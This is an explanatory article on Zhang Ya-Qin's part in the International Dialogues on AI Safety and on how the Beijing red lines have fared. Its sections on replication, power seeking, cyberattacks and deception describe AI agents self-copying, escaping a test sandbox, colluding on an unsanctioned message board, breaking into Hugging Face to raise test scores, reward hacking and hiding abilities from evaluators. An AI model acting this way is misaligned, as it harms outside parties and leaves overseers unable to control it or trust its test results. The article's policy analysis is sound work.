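# Zhang Ya-Qin and the Beijing Statement on AI Red Lines

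## Zhang Ya-Qin's part in the dialogues: what the records show

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤, also written Ya-Qin Zhang) is a computer scientist and former technology executive who founded the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He spent about fifteen years at Microsoft, where he headed its Beijing research laboratory, and then served as president of the Chinese search and AI company Baidu. He is now a chair professor at Tsinghua and a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the country's leading honorary body for engineers. AIR works closely with companies, and its news site lists corporate partnerships alongside his work on AI risk. Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) appears next to a notice of a partnership with Lenovo's research institute. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists*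 (2024), on a later meeting in the same series, appears next to a notice of a joint research centre with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which Chinese, Western and other scientists and governance experts discuss extreme risks from advanced AI and agree on a joint statement. There have been five since October 2023. The statement from the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, named five "red lines" for AI, and Zhang signed it. He founded the series with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In July 2026, all four founders were on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which sets out principles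 for testing, deploying and monitoring AI systems.

### Who runs the dialogues, and how a statement comes about

The Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit, runs the meetings rather than the founders. *Our mission* gives the forum's purpose as global coordination that "minimizes extreme AI risks". According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first dialogue and then founded the forum. It started in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation that acted as its fiscal sponsor, so the forum operated under FAR.AI's legal status until it had its own. FAR.AI announced the completed separation in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), and its chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the forum's board in a personal capacity. The two were still legally one organisation at the time of the Beijing meeting, so FAR.AI's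 account of that meeting comes from an organiser.

Much of the forum's known money comes from American philanthropy. Good Ventures, a US foundation, lists two grants totaling $1,167,513 that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended for the forum's work on AI policy. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 specifically for the dialogues. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. None of these records lists Zhang as an officer or a funder.

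The format borrows from track II diplomacy, in which people who are not negotiating for their governments hold talks and can take ideas back to those who are. Heide co-wrote a guide for organisers of such events, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which draws on the track II literature and the authors' experience. It was published on 31 October 2023, the day the first statement came out. In the dialogues, the experts first talk among themselves for a day or more. These talks produce a consensus text, which participants sign and then, at several of the meetings, present to officials or other policymakers.

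Published accounts give few details of the drafting. For the London meeting of April 2026, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) credits the attending scientists and governance experts as a group with drafting and signing the statement. Nobody has published who wrote which passage of any of the five statements. A signature therefore shows that a person endorsed a statement, but not whether they shaped it.

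Being named as a convener also does not show what else a person did. A convener calls a meeting and lends it their name, a host puts it on, a participant joins the discussion in person or by video, and a signatory endorses the resulting text. One person can do all of these, but doing one does not imply doing the others. Tsinghua AIR reported that only some of the participants at the first dialogue signed. In Shanghai in 2025, Bengio signed after taking part remotely, according to the Huanqiu reporter 古雨 (2025) in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*.

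### Who convened the Beijing meeting

The records support calling Zhang a co-convener only of the first dialogue, which took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They do not show that he co-convened the Beijing meeting, although he helped to found the series, lives and works in Beijing, and signed the Beijing statement.

There is good evidence that Zhang co-convened the Ditchley meeting. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded, names Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang as the meeting's conveners. It quotes Zhang, lists him fourth among 19 signatories, and separately lists the partner institutions, which were CHAI itself, FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation. Tsinghua AIR gave the same four names in Chinese with the verb 联合召集 ("jointly convened"), and reported that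 more than 20 experts met from 18 to 20 October. Some lists date the meeting to 31 October, which is when the statement came out. CHAI and AIR are the home institutions of two of the conveners, so neither is an independent source, but their accounts agree and no other account contradicts them.

The idea of red lines in the Beijing text had already come up at that first meeting. A red line, as these groups use the term, is a capability, action or effect of an AI system that its proponents say must never be allowed. The Ditchley signatories recommended that governments define such lines and shut down any system that crossed one. They also warned of loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They did not specify the lines, which the Beijing signatories listed five months later. Zhang's best-documented role is as convener of the Ditchley meeting, and there is less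 evidence of his part in the Beijing one.

The organisers published *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) within a week of the Beijing dialogue. They name the Safe AI Forum as host, in collaboration with the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute in the city, but do not name any conveners. The participants they mention include Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, and BAAI's founding and current chairmen. They quote only Bengio. They do not mention Zhang Ya-Qin, although five months earlier the same network had named him as a convener and quoted him in its press release.

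Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based organisation that follows Chinese AI safety policy, names the same hosts and reports 24 signatories. It mentions Zhang Ya-Qin only later, in an item on research funding, where the editors note that he and Zhang HongJiang had both signed the dialogues' statements. This confirms his signature from outside the organising team, but the newsletter mentions no other role for him in the meeting.

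Zhang Ya-Qin is easy to confuse with Zhang HongJiang (张宏江), the founding chairman of BAAI, which was one of the host institutions. Both men signed the Ditchley and Beijing statements, and Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, lists Zhang HongJiang as a visiting professor. In an account of who organized the Beijing meeting, "Zhang" probably means Zhang HongJiang.

The word "convened" has probably caused some confusion too. In its English announcement of the September 2024 Venice dialogue, Tsinghua AIR wrote that Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang "convened for the third in a series" of dialogues. The verb has no object here and means only that they met, though a quick reader could take it to mean that they organized the dialogue. Tsinghua AIR's Chinese report, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), confirms that the four attended (出席) a meeting that the Safe AI Forum and the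 Berggruen Institute, a think tank, jointly hosted.

A photo caption in that Chinese report does call the four the initiators (发起人) of the dialogues. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) similarly calls them "founding members". Both titles refer to starting the series, and the IIIS article specifies that the four "co-initiated" the first dialogue, in October 2023. Zhang can accurately be called a founder of the dialogues, but calling him a convener of each one goes too far, because it includes meetings for which the organisers name only hosts.

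Zhang may have done more in Beijing than anyone wrote down. AIR covered the Ditchley, Venice and London dialogues, each time with his name in a headline, and one might expect it to do the same for a meeting in its own city if its dean had convened it. No AIR report on the Beijing meeting has come to light, nor has a participant's account that describes his part. The lack of records doesn't prove that he did no more, since a news site can lose pages or skip events, but there is no positive evidence that he did.

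### Attendance and signatures across the five meetings

The table shows what is recorded about Zhang's part in each dialogue. "No record" means that no reliable account places him in that role, though he may still have had it.

| Dialogue | Convened | Attended | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park), October 2023 | Yes, with Bengio, Yao and Russell | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No record | Likely, but no account names him | Yes |
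| Venice, September 2024 | No record | Yes | Probably |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | No record | No record | Unconfirmed |
| London, April 2026 | No record | Yes | Yes |

The entry for Zhang's attendance in Beijing is an inference. Most signatories of these statements attended in person, and Zhang was in Beijing two weeks after the dialogue. 中国发展研究基金会's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) records that he spoke on an AI governance panel with Xue Lan on 24 March at the China Development Forum, a yearly meeting of officials, executives and scholars. This makes his attendance at the dialogue plausible but doesn't confirm it, since Bengio was able to sign the Shanghai text from another continent.

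Zhang certainly attended the dialogue in Venice. The AIR report records his attendance, and *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article in the Berggruen Institute's magazine *Noema*, includes a photograph of him standing with Russell, Yao and Bengio at the venue. The photograph is better evidence than the article's text, which mistakenly places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park instead of Ditchley Park. The British government opened its AI summit at Bletchley the day after the Ditchley statement came out. It is less certain that Zhang signed the Venice statement. Tsinghua AIR's English announcement names him among the scientists and describes the statement as "signed by the scientists", and the organisers have counted him as a signatory. But the AIR reports include no list of names, even in the one that reprints the whole statement in two languages. He probably signed, but it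 would take an official list from the time to settle the matter.

The main gap in the records is whether Zhang signed the Shanghai statement. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) names Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan and several others as signatories, and 古雨 names Hinton and all three of Zhang's co-founders. Neither mentions Zhang, and the organisers did not name him among the prominent people present. However, both lists are openly incomplete. Concordia AI's ends with "various other experts", so he may have signed without being named. Anyone citing him in support of the statement should check the official list first.

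The records of Zhang's part in the London dialogue are clearer. Tsinghua AIR reports that he was at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026 and appeared in the front row of the group photograph with the other three founders. Tsinghua IIIS lists him among those who signed.

### The two days in Beijing

The Beijing meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the organisers, is the source of almost everything publicly known about how the meeting went. On the first day, which combined technical and governance sessions, scientists presented their research agendas in AI safety and the group discussed what a regulatory regime might look like. The organisers say this discussion "culminated" in the statement, whose red lines cover autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking,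 help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The organisers do not describe how the group chose those five, whether it considered and dropped others, or who argued for what. For a reader interested in Zhang's own view, this is the most serious gap in the record, because this is where he could have influenced the text.

Concordia AI highlighted three signatories from outside academia: Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Zhang Peng of the AI developer Zhipu AI; and Li Hang of ByteDance. The editors found the signatures of Zhang Peng and Li Hang notable because neither had voiced much concern about the risks of frontier AI before. They added that the statement has no binding requirements, so the signatures did not commit Zhipu AI or ByteDance to any particular safety measure. Zhang Ya-Qin's signature likewise did not commit him or the companies that work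 with AIR to any particular measure.

On the second day the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI start-up 01.AI. They presented the red lines and discussed existential risk and the need for international cooperation. The organisers report that "officials expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but they do not name or quote the officials or identify their ministries. Concordia AI, whose newsletter normally follows closely what Chinese officials say about AI safety, covered the statement and its signatories but did not mention the session. The officials may well have been enthusiastic, but the only people on record as having seen this are those who presented the proposal.

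## The Beijing statement: five red lines and how they have fared

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the scientists signed in Beijing, consists of five red lines and a plan for enforcing them. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at later dialogues. The table gives a paraphrase of each line and the words most open to dispute.

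| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the line restricts | Disputable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without people's approval and help, or build another system at least about as able | What a system is able to do | "explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | Take actions that give it too much power and influence | What a system does | "unduly" |
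| Assisting weapon development | Make people much better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | How far a system helps others | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm | What a system is able to do | "serious", "equivalent harm" |
| Deception | Regularly mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other lines | What a system is able to do | "consistently" |

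The lines restrict different things, so showing that a system has crossed them takes different kinds of evidence. A system crosses a limit on ability as soon as it has the ability, even if it never uses it, so a laboratory test can be enough to show a breach. The line on seeking power is about conduct, so a test of ability can't settle whether a system has crossed it. Whether a system has crossed the weapons line depends on the people who use it and on what they could already do without it. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement as a precedent, makes a simpler distinction between harmful uses of AI by people and harmful behaviour by AI systems. Of the Beijing lines, only the one on weapons is mainly about use by people.

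Tests for the other four red lines depend on the one against deception. Developers and regulators find out whether a system can copy itself or attack a network largely by testing it. If a system could reliably hide such abilities, passing those tests would be very little evidence that it lacked them.

*Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Guan and colleagues, calls the five lines "somewhat ad hoc" and objects that no theory supports them. Zeng, Guan and colleagues accept the statement as a first step, but argue that a framework would make the purpose of each line clearer and help people revise the list as evidence comes in. The criticism seems fair, since the signatories never explained why they chose these five. But a regulator could not use a theory to decide how much help with a weapon is "substantial", and the lack of such thresholds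 has caused more difficulty since 2024 than the lack of a theory.

### Replication and self-improvement

The best-known evidence on copying dates from December 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten trials. Meta's model copied itself in 50 per cent of cases and Alibaba's in 90 per cent, according to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* (2025). *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025) again reported a high success rate. In that study the researchers told the systems to copy themselves, so the results show what the systems can do, not what they would do unprompted. The researchers added that a malicious person could give the same instruction.

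These results probably put some systems over the Beijing line as worded. A system that can copy itself unaided has that ability whoever asks, although one could object that the researchers' instruction was a form of human approval. The wording sets a low bar, though, because copying files to another machine is a fairly ordinary computing task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a more demanding definition, in which a system also spreads across computing infrastructure and adapts to obstacles. By August 2025 models could do parts of this, such as setting up cloud servers. But OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and autonomous replication was estimated to require tasks that take weeks.

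The gap has narrowed since then. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier AI models, produces these task-length estimates. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is 12 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That is still well short of weeks, but stronger models have come out since. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a more direct assessment, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on its own without people knowing. The finding is about starting such a deployment, and keeping one going against people trying to stop it would be harder.

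The best evidence on self-improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and interviews with roughly 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

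That figure is quite uncertain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the main analysis, which combined many benchmarks into one score, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its subjective estimate was that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the increase.

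Even a doubling of speed would not cross the Beijing line, which permits improvement that people approve and help with. METR mainly describes people doing research with AI. One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, and that with AI they now test many more. The line sets no limit on speed, so a company could improve its systems dangerously fast and still comply.

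The wording becomes harder to apply as people do less of the work. Anthropic's staff described early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training. Suppose a manager approves a training run and AI agents then do everything else. The new model would have human approval but no human assistance, and the signatories asked for both. It is also unclear whether a general instruction to improve the training code counts as "explicit" approval of each change.

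Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which depends on the pace of progress rather than on who approved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company had already crossed it. Later that month, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. Research can therefore meet a company's own threshold without crossing the Beijing line.

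### Power seeking

The most relevant case is a security breach in July 2026. OpenAI had turned off the guardrails on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model for a cybersecurity test, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). The models broke out of their isolated environment, reached the open internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that they obtained information there that helped them score higher on the test.

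Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) recounts that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had collaborated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

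Whether this was power seeking depends on what "unduly" means. The agents gained access nobody had given them, including to internal credentials at Hugging Face. If any unauthorised access is undue, they crossed the line. But the signatories may have meant lasting power over people or institutions, and the agents' apparent aim was a better test score. The broader reading is easier to enforce, because an investigator can check whether anyone gave permission, but it would turn many small infractions into breaches of a red line. METR's finding on rogue deployments doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns ability and motive rather than conduct.

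Booth also reports that OpenAI had shut down a different internal deployment after it escaped its test environment, and that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an internal deployment of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites a US security firm as saying that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment. None of these accounts describes an agent holding lasting power.

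### Help with weapons: a worked example

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the means they already had. The most reliable way to measure it is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people at random to work with or without the AI, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

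The researchers gave complex biological tasks to novices with and without access to large language models. The preregistered main outcome was whether people completed three tasks in sequence that model a genetics workflow. Access to AI did not improve completion rates, but few people in either group finished, which makes the result much less informative. If 5 in 100 people finished without AI and AI doubled their chances, we would expect only five more to finish, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

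In exploratory analyses, the researchers found that AI made it easier for novices to start tasks and helped them get further through the protocols. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. The researchers suggest that a demonstration may teach some laboratory skills, such as judging cell health by eye, better than text does.

This is probably not a "substantial" increase in ability for novices doing lab work with models from mid-2025. But the Beijing line is about *designing* weapons, while the trial measured hands-on work. The line applies to any actor, including trained biologists who don't need help with the basics. The models in the trial are also more than a year old.

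Computer-based tests come closer than the laboratory trial to measuring help with design. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 10 biology novices from non-scientific fields for written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds for coding tasks. Such a study can measure how much AI helps people find answers and write code, but it doesn't test the laboratory skills on which most novices in the other trial got stuck. The researchers who ran the laboratory trial also say benchmarks may overestimate how useful AI is to untrained people. A regulator couldn't use either kind of study to determine whether the red line has been crossed until someone decides how much uplift is too much, and for whom.

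### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger. ExploitGym, a benchmark that university researchers published in May 2026, contains 898 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities, and a system succeeds if it turns a reported flaw into a working attack. According to Willison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (about 17 per cent), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54, and the other systems on fewer than 15 each. The tests took place under controlled conditions, and a working attack on one flaw is only part of a real intrusion.

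The Hugging Face breach was a real intrusion. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and said an autonomous agent carried out the breach from end to end, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). The agents therefore meet the "autonomously" part of the line. Booth calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, so on an ordinary reading the harm doesn't amount to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

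However, the line is about what a system is able to do, so the harm in one case does not settle whether it has been crossed. The agents broke into a real company to get test material, and Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Agents with this level of skill could very likely have caused serious losses somewhere. Some systems have therefore probably crossed this line, though the July case did not produce the harm that the signatories described.

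A government could still define "serious" much more narrowly. Booth notes that recent laws in California and New York require companies to disclose a critical safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach.

### Deception

The evidence on deception is harder to interpret. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several chances to notice its agents' activity, going back to late May. But OpenAI could have missed it without being misled, and an OpenAI employee told Booth that the system the company uses to evaluate models had no monitoring by default. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses tampering with infrastructure and reward hacking, in which a system exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task. Both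 can give developers a false picture of what a system can do, but neither necessarily involves hiding a dangerous ability.

Thorbecke writes that some Chinese agents, like some American models, have shown deceptive tendencies, and that the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek warns in a co-written paper that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

To cross the line, a system would have to mislead its designers or regulators *consistently*, and specifically about the other red lines. The known cases fall short of that, but they are only the ones people caught. A system that deceived its testers every time would produce clean test results, so the lack of a proven breach is weaker evidence here than it would be for cyberattacks.

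### The enforcement plan

The signatories asked governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Each government would then know which advanced systems exist within its borders and have ways to stop the dangerous ones. National regulators would also adopt globally aligned rules, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. This would give even a reluctant government a commercial reason to regulate.

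Market access is probably the weakest part of the plan. It works on products that companies sell, but the 2026 escapes happened during internal tests and deployments, and the OpenAI case involved a model not yet on the market. It would also do little about an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Registering training runs could reach unreleased systems, and events since 2024 have strengthened the case for it.

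Developers would also carry the burden of proof. IDAIS signatories wanted them to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Anthropic's public risk reports voluntarily approximate this, and METR's reviews of them suggest that such a demonstration is difficult. METR (2026) found in May that one report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a level of capability meant to trigger stricter precautions.

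An outside reviewer also depends on the developer for evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in, and that METR takes no payment for such work but accepts access and computing credits from AI companies. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. Under the Beijing plan, a regulator would presumably see that evidence even if the public did not.

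Finally, the signatories called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, backed that share at a Shanghai forum in July 2024, according to Concordia AI (2024). Zhang HongJiang, a signatory, argued for at least 10 or 15 per cent in the same month as the Beijing meeting, and Zhang Ya-Qin's figure is also below a third. Concordia AI still considered it promising that individual signatories were calling for any minimum.

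### Can agreement come in time?

At the same Shanghai forum, Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the usual approach "safety by agreement" and argued for putting "safety in parallel" first. National leaders might find it hard to agree on AI safety straight away, he said, so technical and policy experts in China and the United States should begin by comparing good practice. Each country could then make its own systems safer without waiting for a treaty, and the exchange might make a treaty easier to reach.

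The record since 2024 supports his concern about timing. The signatories wanted tests for the red lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. By the end of 2026, systems were capable of at least simple self-copying and probably cyberattacks, and people still disagreed about what the lines meant. Thorbecke makes a similar case for direct exchange between companies and researchers, because an official channel for reporting incidents is used only after something has gone wrong.

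The signatories argued for a binding regime on the grounds that a danger on this scale needs coordination between states, and they pointed to the scientific and governmental cooperation that helped to avert nuclear war. Parallel measures leave each company and country free to drop them when safety becomes expensive, and give outsiders no right to check compliance. METR saw Anthropic's data because Anthropic allowed it to, and the public learned the source of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Sheehan's approach is the more realistic way to begin, but it includes no way to deal with a developer that refuses to take part.

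## The other joint statements, and what governments did with them

The dialogues have produced four statements besides the Beijing one. Over two and a half years, the signatories' demands became more detailed. By the London meeting in April 2026, their main worry had shifted from AI systems escaping human control to people using AI for attacks. Zhang signed the Oxford and London statements and very probably the Venice one.

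### Oxford: most of the later demands in outline

The Oxford statement, from the October 2023 meeting at Ditchley Park, already contains much of what the later statements say. In the text that CHAI published, the signatories call for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, and say AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track incidents and require independent audits.

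One demand that deserves more attention is that developers give the authorities predictions of how their systems will behave in outside tests and after release. A regulator could check those predictions against what happened, and repeated errors would show that the developer didn't understand its own system.

The one-third spending share in the Beijing statement also comes from the Oxford statement. The Oxford statement warns that even AI systems that do what their designers intend could destabilise existing institutions, a warning missing from the Venice and London texts.

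### Venice: a procedure for the red lines

The Venice meeting of September 2024 focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The Oxford signatories had already used the Venice statement's best-known phrase, that AI safety is a "global public good", in English. The Chinese wording changed from "a common interest of the world" (全球的共同利益) in Oxford to the economists' term for a global public good (全球公共产品) in Venice. Everyone benefits from a public good whether or not they paid for it, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. That is a reason for joint funding and joint rules, which the signatories went on to propose.

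The signatories wanted an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. It would first ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, such as registering models and agreeing on tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response). Later it could set standards for checking compliance, which states could enforce through market access, as in the Beijing plan. The signatories also asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

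The main addition was an early-warning threshold below each red line. An imagined model shows how the procedure would work. Suppose a government sets its threshold for cyberattacks at 30 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. (The signatories gave no figures, so all the numbers here are invented.)

An early version of the model scores 10 per cent. The company has registered it, and because the score is below the threshold, only limited testing is necessary. The company can release the model, but it has to keep testing later versions.

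A later version scores 45 per cent. This doesn't prove that it has crossed the red line, since a test on known flaws is easier than attacking a well-defended company, but its developer must now submit a safety case. The final Venice text defines this as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The developer might argue that the model has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious attack in its first year. It would have to support this with evidence about the model, and describe its own incentives and lines of responsibility. Independent auditors would get access to staff, systems and records to check the claims, and the government could require outside experts to approve the case.

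If the experts approve, the company releases the model and monitoring begins. Automated checks test whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. For example, if the case assumed that only vetted security firms would use the model, and somebody connects it to an unprotected public website, the checks should shut the model down safely. Other countries could accept the approval if their own requirements were comparable.

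This plan is much more usable than the Beijing one, but it has weak points. It relies on the test score, so a model that hid its abilities and scored 10 per cent instead of 45 would never need a safety case. Developers may also be unable to produce a safety case. A new kind of AI system lacks the long record of failures that engineers in other fields can often draw on, and the signatories themselves wrote that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model.

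The Venice statement is also unclear about timing. Its summary requires a safety case before deployment, but its detailed section says states could also demand approval before further training. A check only before public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach.

### A third, or "a significant fraction"?

Two published versions of the Venice statement have different targets for new global funds for independent safety research. In the recommendations Gardels printed in *Noema*, the funds should eventually reach a third of AI research and development. In the version Tsinghua AIR published, they should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development.

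The AIR wording is almost certainly final. AIR took its article from the Safe AI Forum's WeChat account, and the official Chinese translation there gives no figure either. An archived copy of the official text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), also has "a significant fraction". *Noema* probably printed a late draft. Other small differences fit this explanation. For example, in the *Noema* version a safety case has to show a low probability of harm "in a transparent, explainable manner", a phrase missing from the final text.

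The Venice statement is therefore not evidence that Zhang supports a one-third share, although the Oxford and Beijing statements are. Even the proposal in the *Noema* version differs from those two. The Oxford signatories wanted developers and public funders to devote a third of their own budgets to safety, whereas the Venice funds would pay for independent research with money from states, philanthropists, companies and experts. Independent funds worth a third of all AI research and development would have been an enormous demand, which may be why the signatories softened it.

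### Shanghai: from future risk to present behaviour

The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 was about deception and AI systems possibly escaping human control. According to the organisers' summary on FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the signatories stated that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI thought much of the statement echoed earlier ones, but noted that those had described the risks as largely in the future.

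Whether a system can do something (capability) is a separate claim from whether it tends to do it without being told (propensity). Propensity is more worrying but harder to establish, because researchers often have to build an artificial situation to bring the behaviour out, and a critic can always ask whether it would happen elsewhere.

The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and "global verifiable red lines" on what AI must never do. These red lines limit conduct, whereas the Beijing list had limited both conduct and ability. Limits on conduct are easier to defend, since a company can't reasonably object to a rule against its model deceiving inspectors. But a regulator can usually act on them only after a system has done something wrong, while a limit on ability lets the regulator act earlier. Venice's early-warning thresholds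 would partly make up for this, so the two approaches work better together.

Zhang's signature on the Shanghai statement remains unconfirmed. Further evidence for it comes from an unofficial copy of the dialogues' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which lists him as a signatory. But the copy omits him from the Venice list, while FAR.AI's page includes him, so it is not reliable enough to settle the question.

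### London: misuse, and a forecast for one year

In London, the signatories addressed the harm that terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors could do with AI. They argued that AI lowers the skill needed to cause harm and increases the harm a skilled person can cause. In the text that Tsinghua AIR published, they predicted that "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they expected significant damage in that time.

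The prediction runs to April 2027 and will be hard to score, because the signatories gave no probability and didn't say which capabilities count. It could come true quickly if finding an unknown flaw in a major browser is enough, since they wrote that frontier systems could already do this, but it is a far bolder claim if it means shutting down a power grid. The Hugging Face breach doesn't settle whether the prediction is right, because the prediction is about who has access to these capabilities, and the agents in that breach belonged to a leading AI company. The outcome depends largely on how soon similar abilities appear in open-weight models.

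The English original and the official Chinese translation also differ in places. The English says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English describes significant damage in the coming year as "likely", but the Chinese uses 可能, which usually means "may". The English is the better text for holding Zhang to the forecast.

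To limit the damage, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A "legal compact" would make the thresholds binding, but they did not say whether this meant a treaty, national laws or contracts with companies. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release, but did not ask for a permanent ban. Developers would use the time to let trusted defenders repair the flaws a model could exploit.

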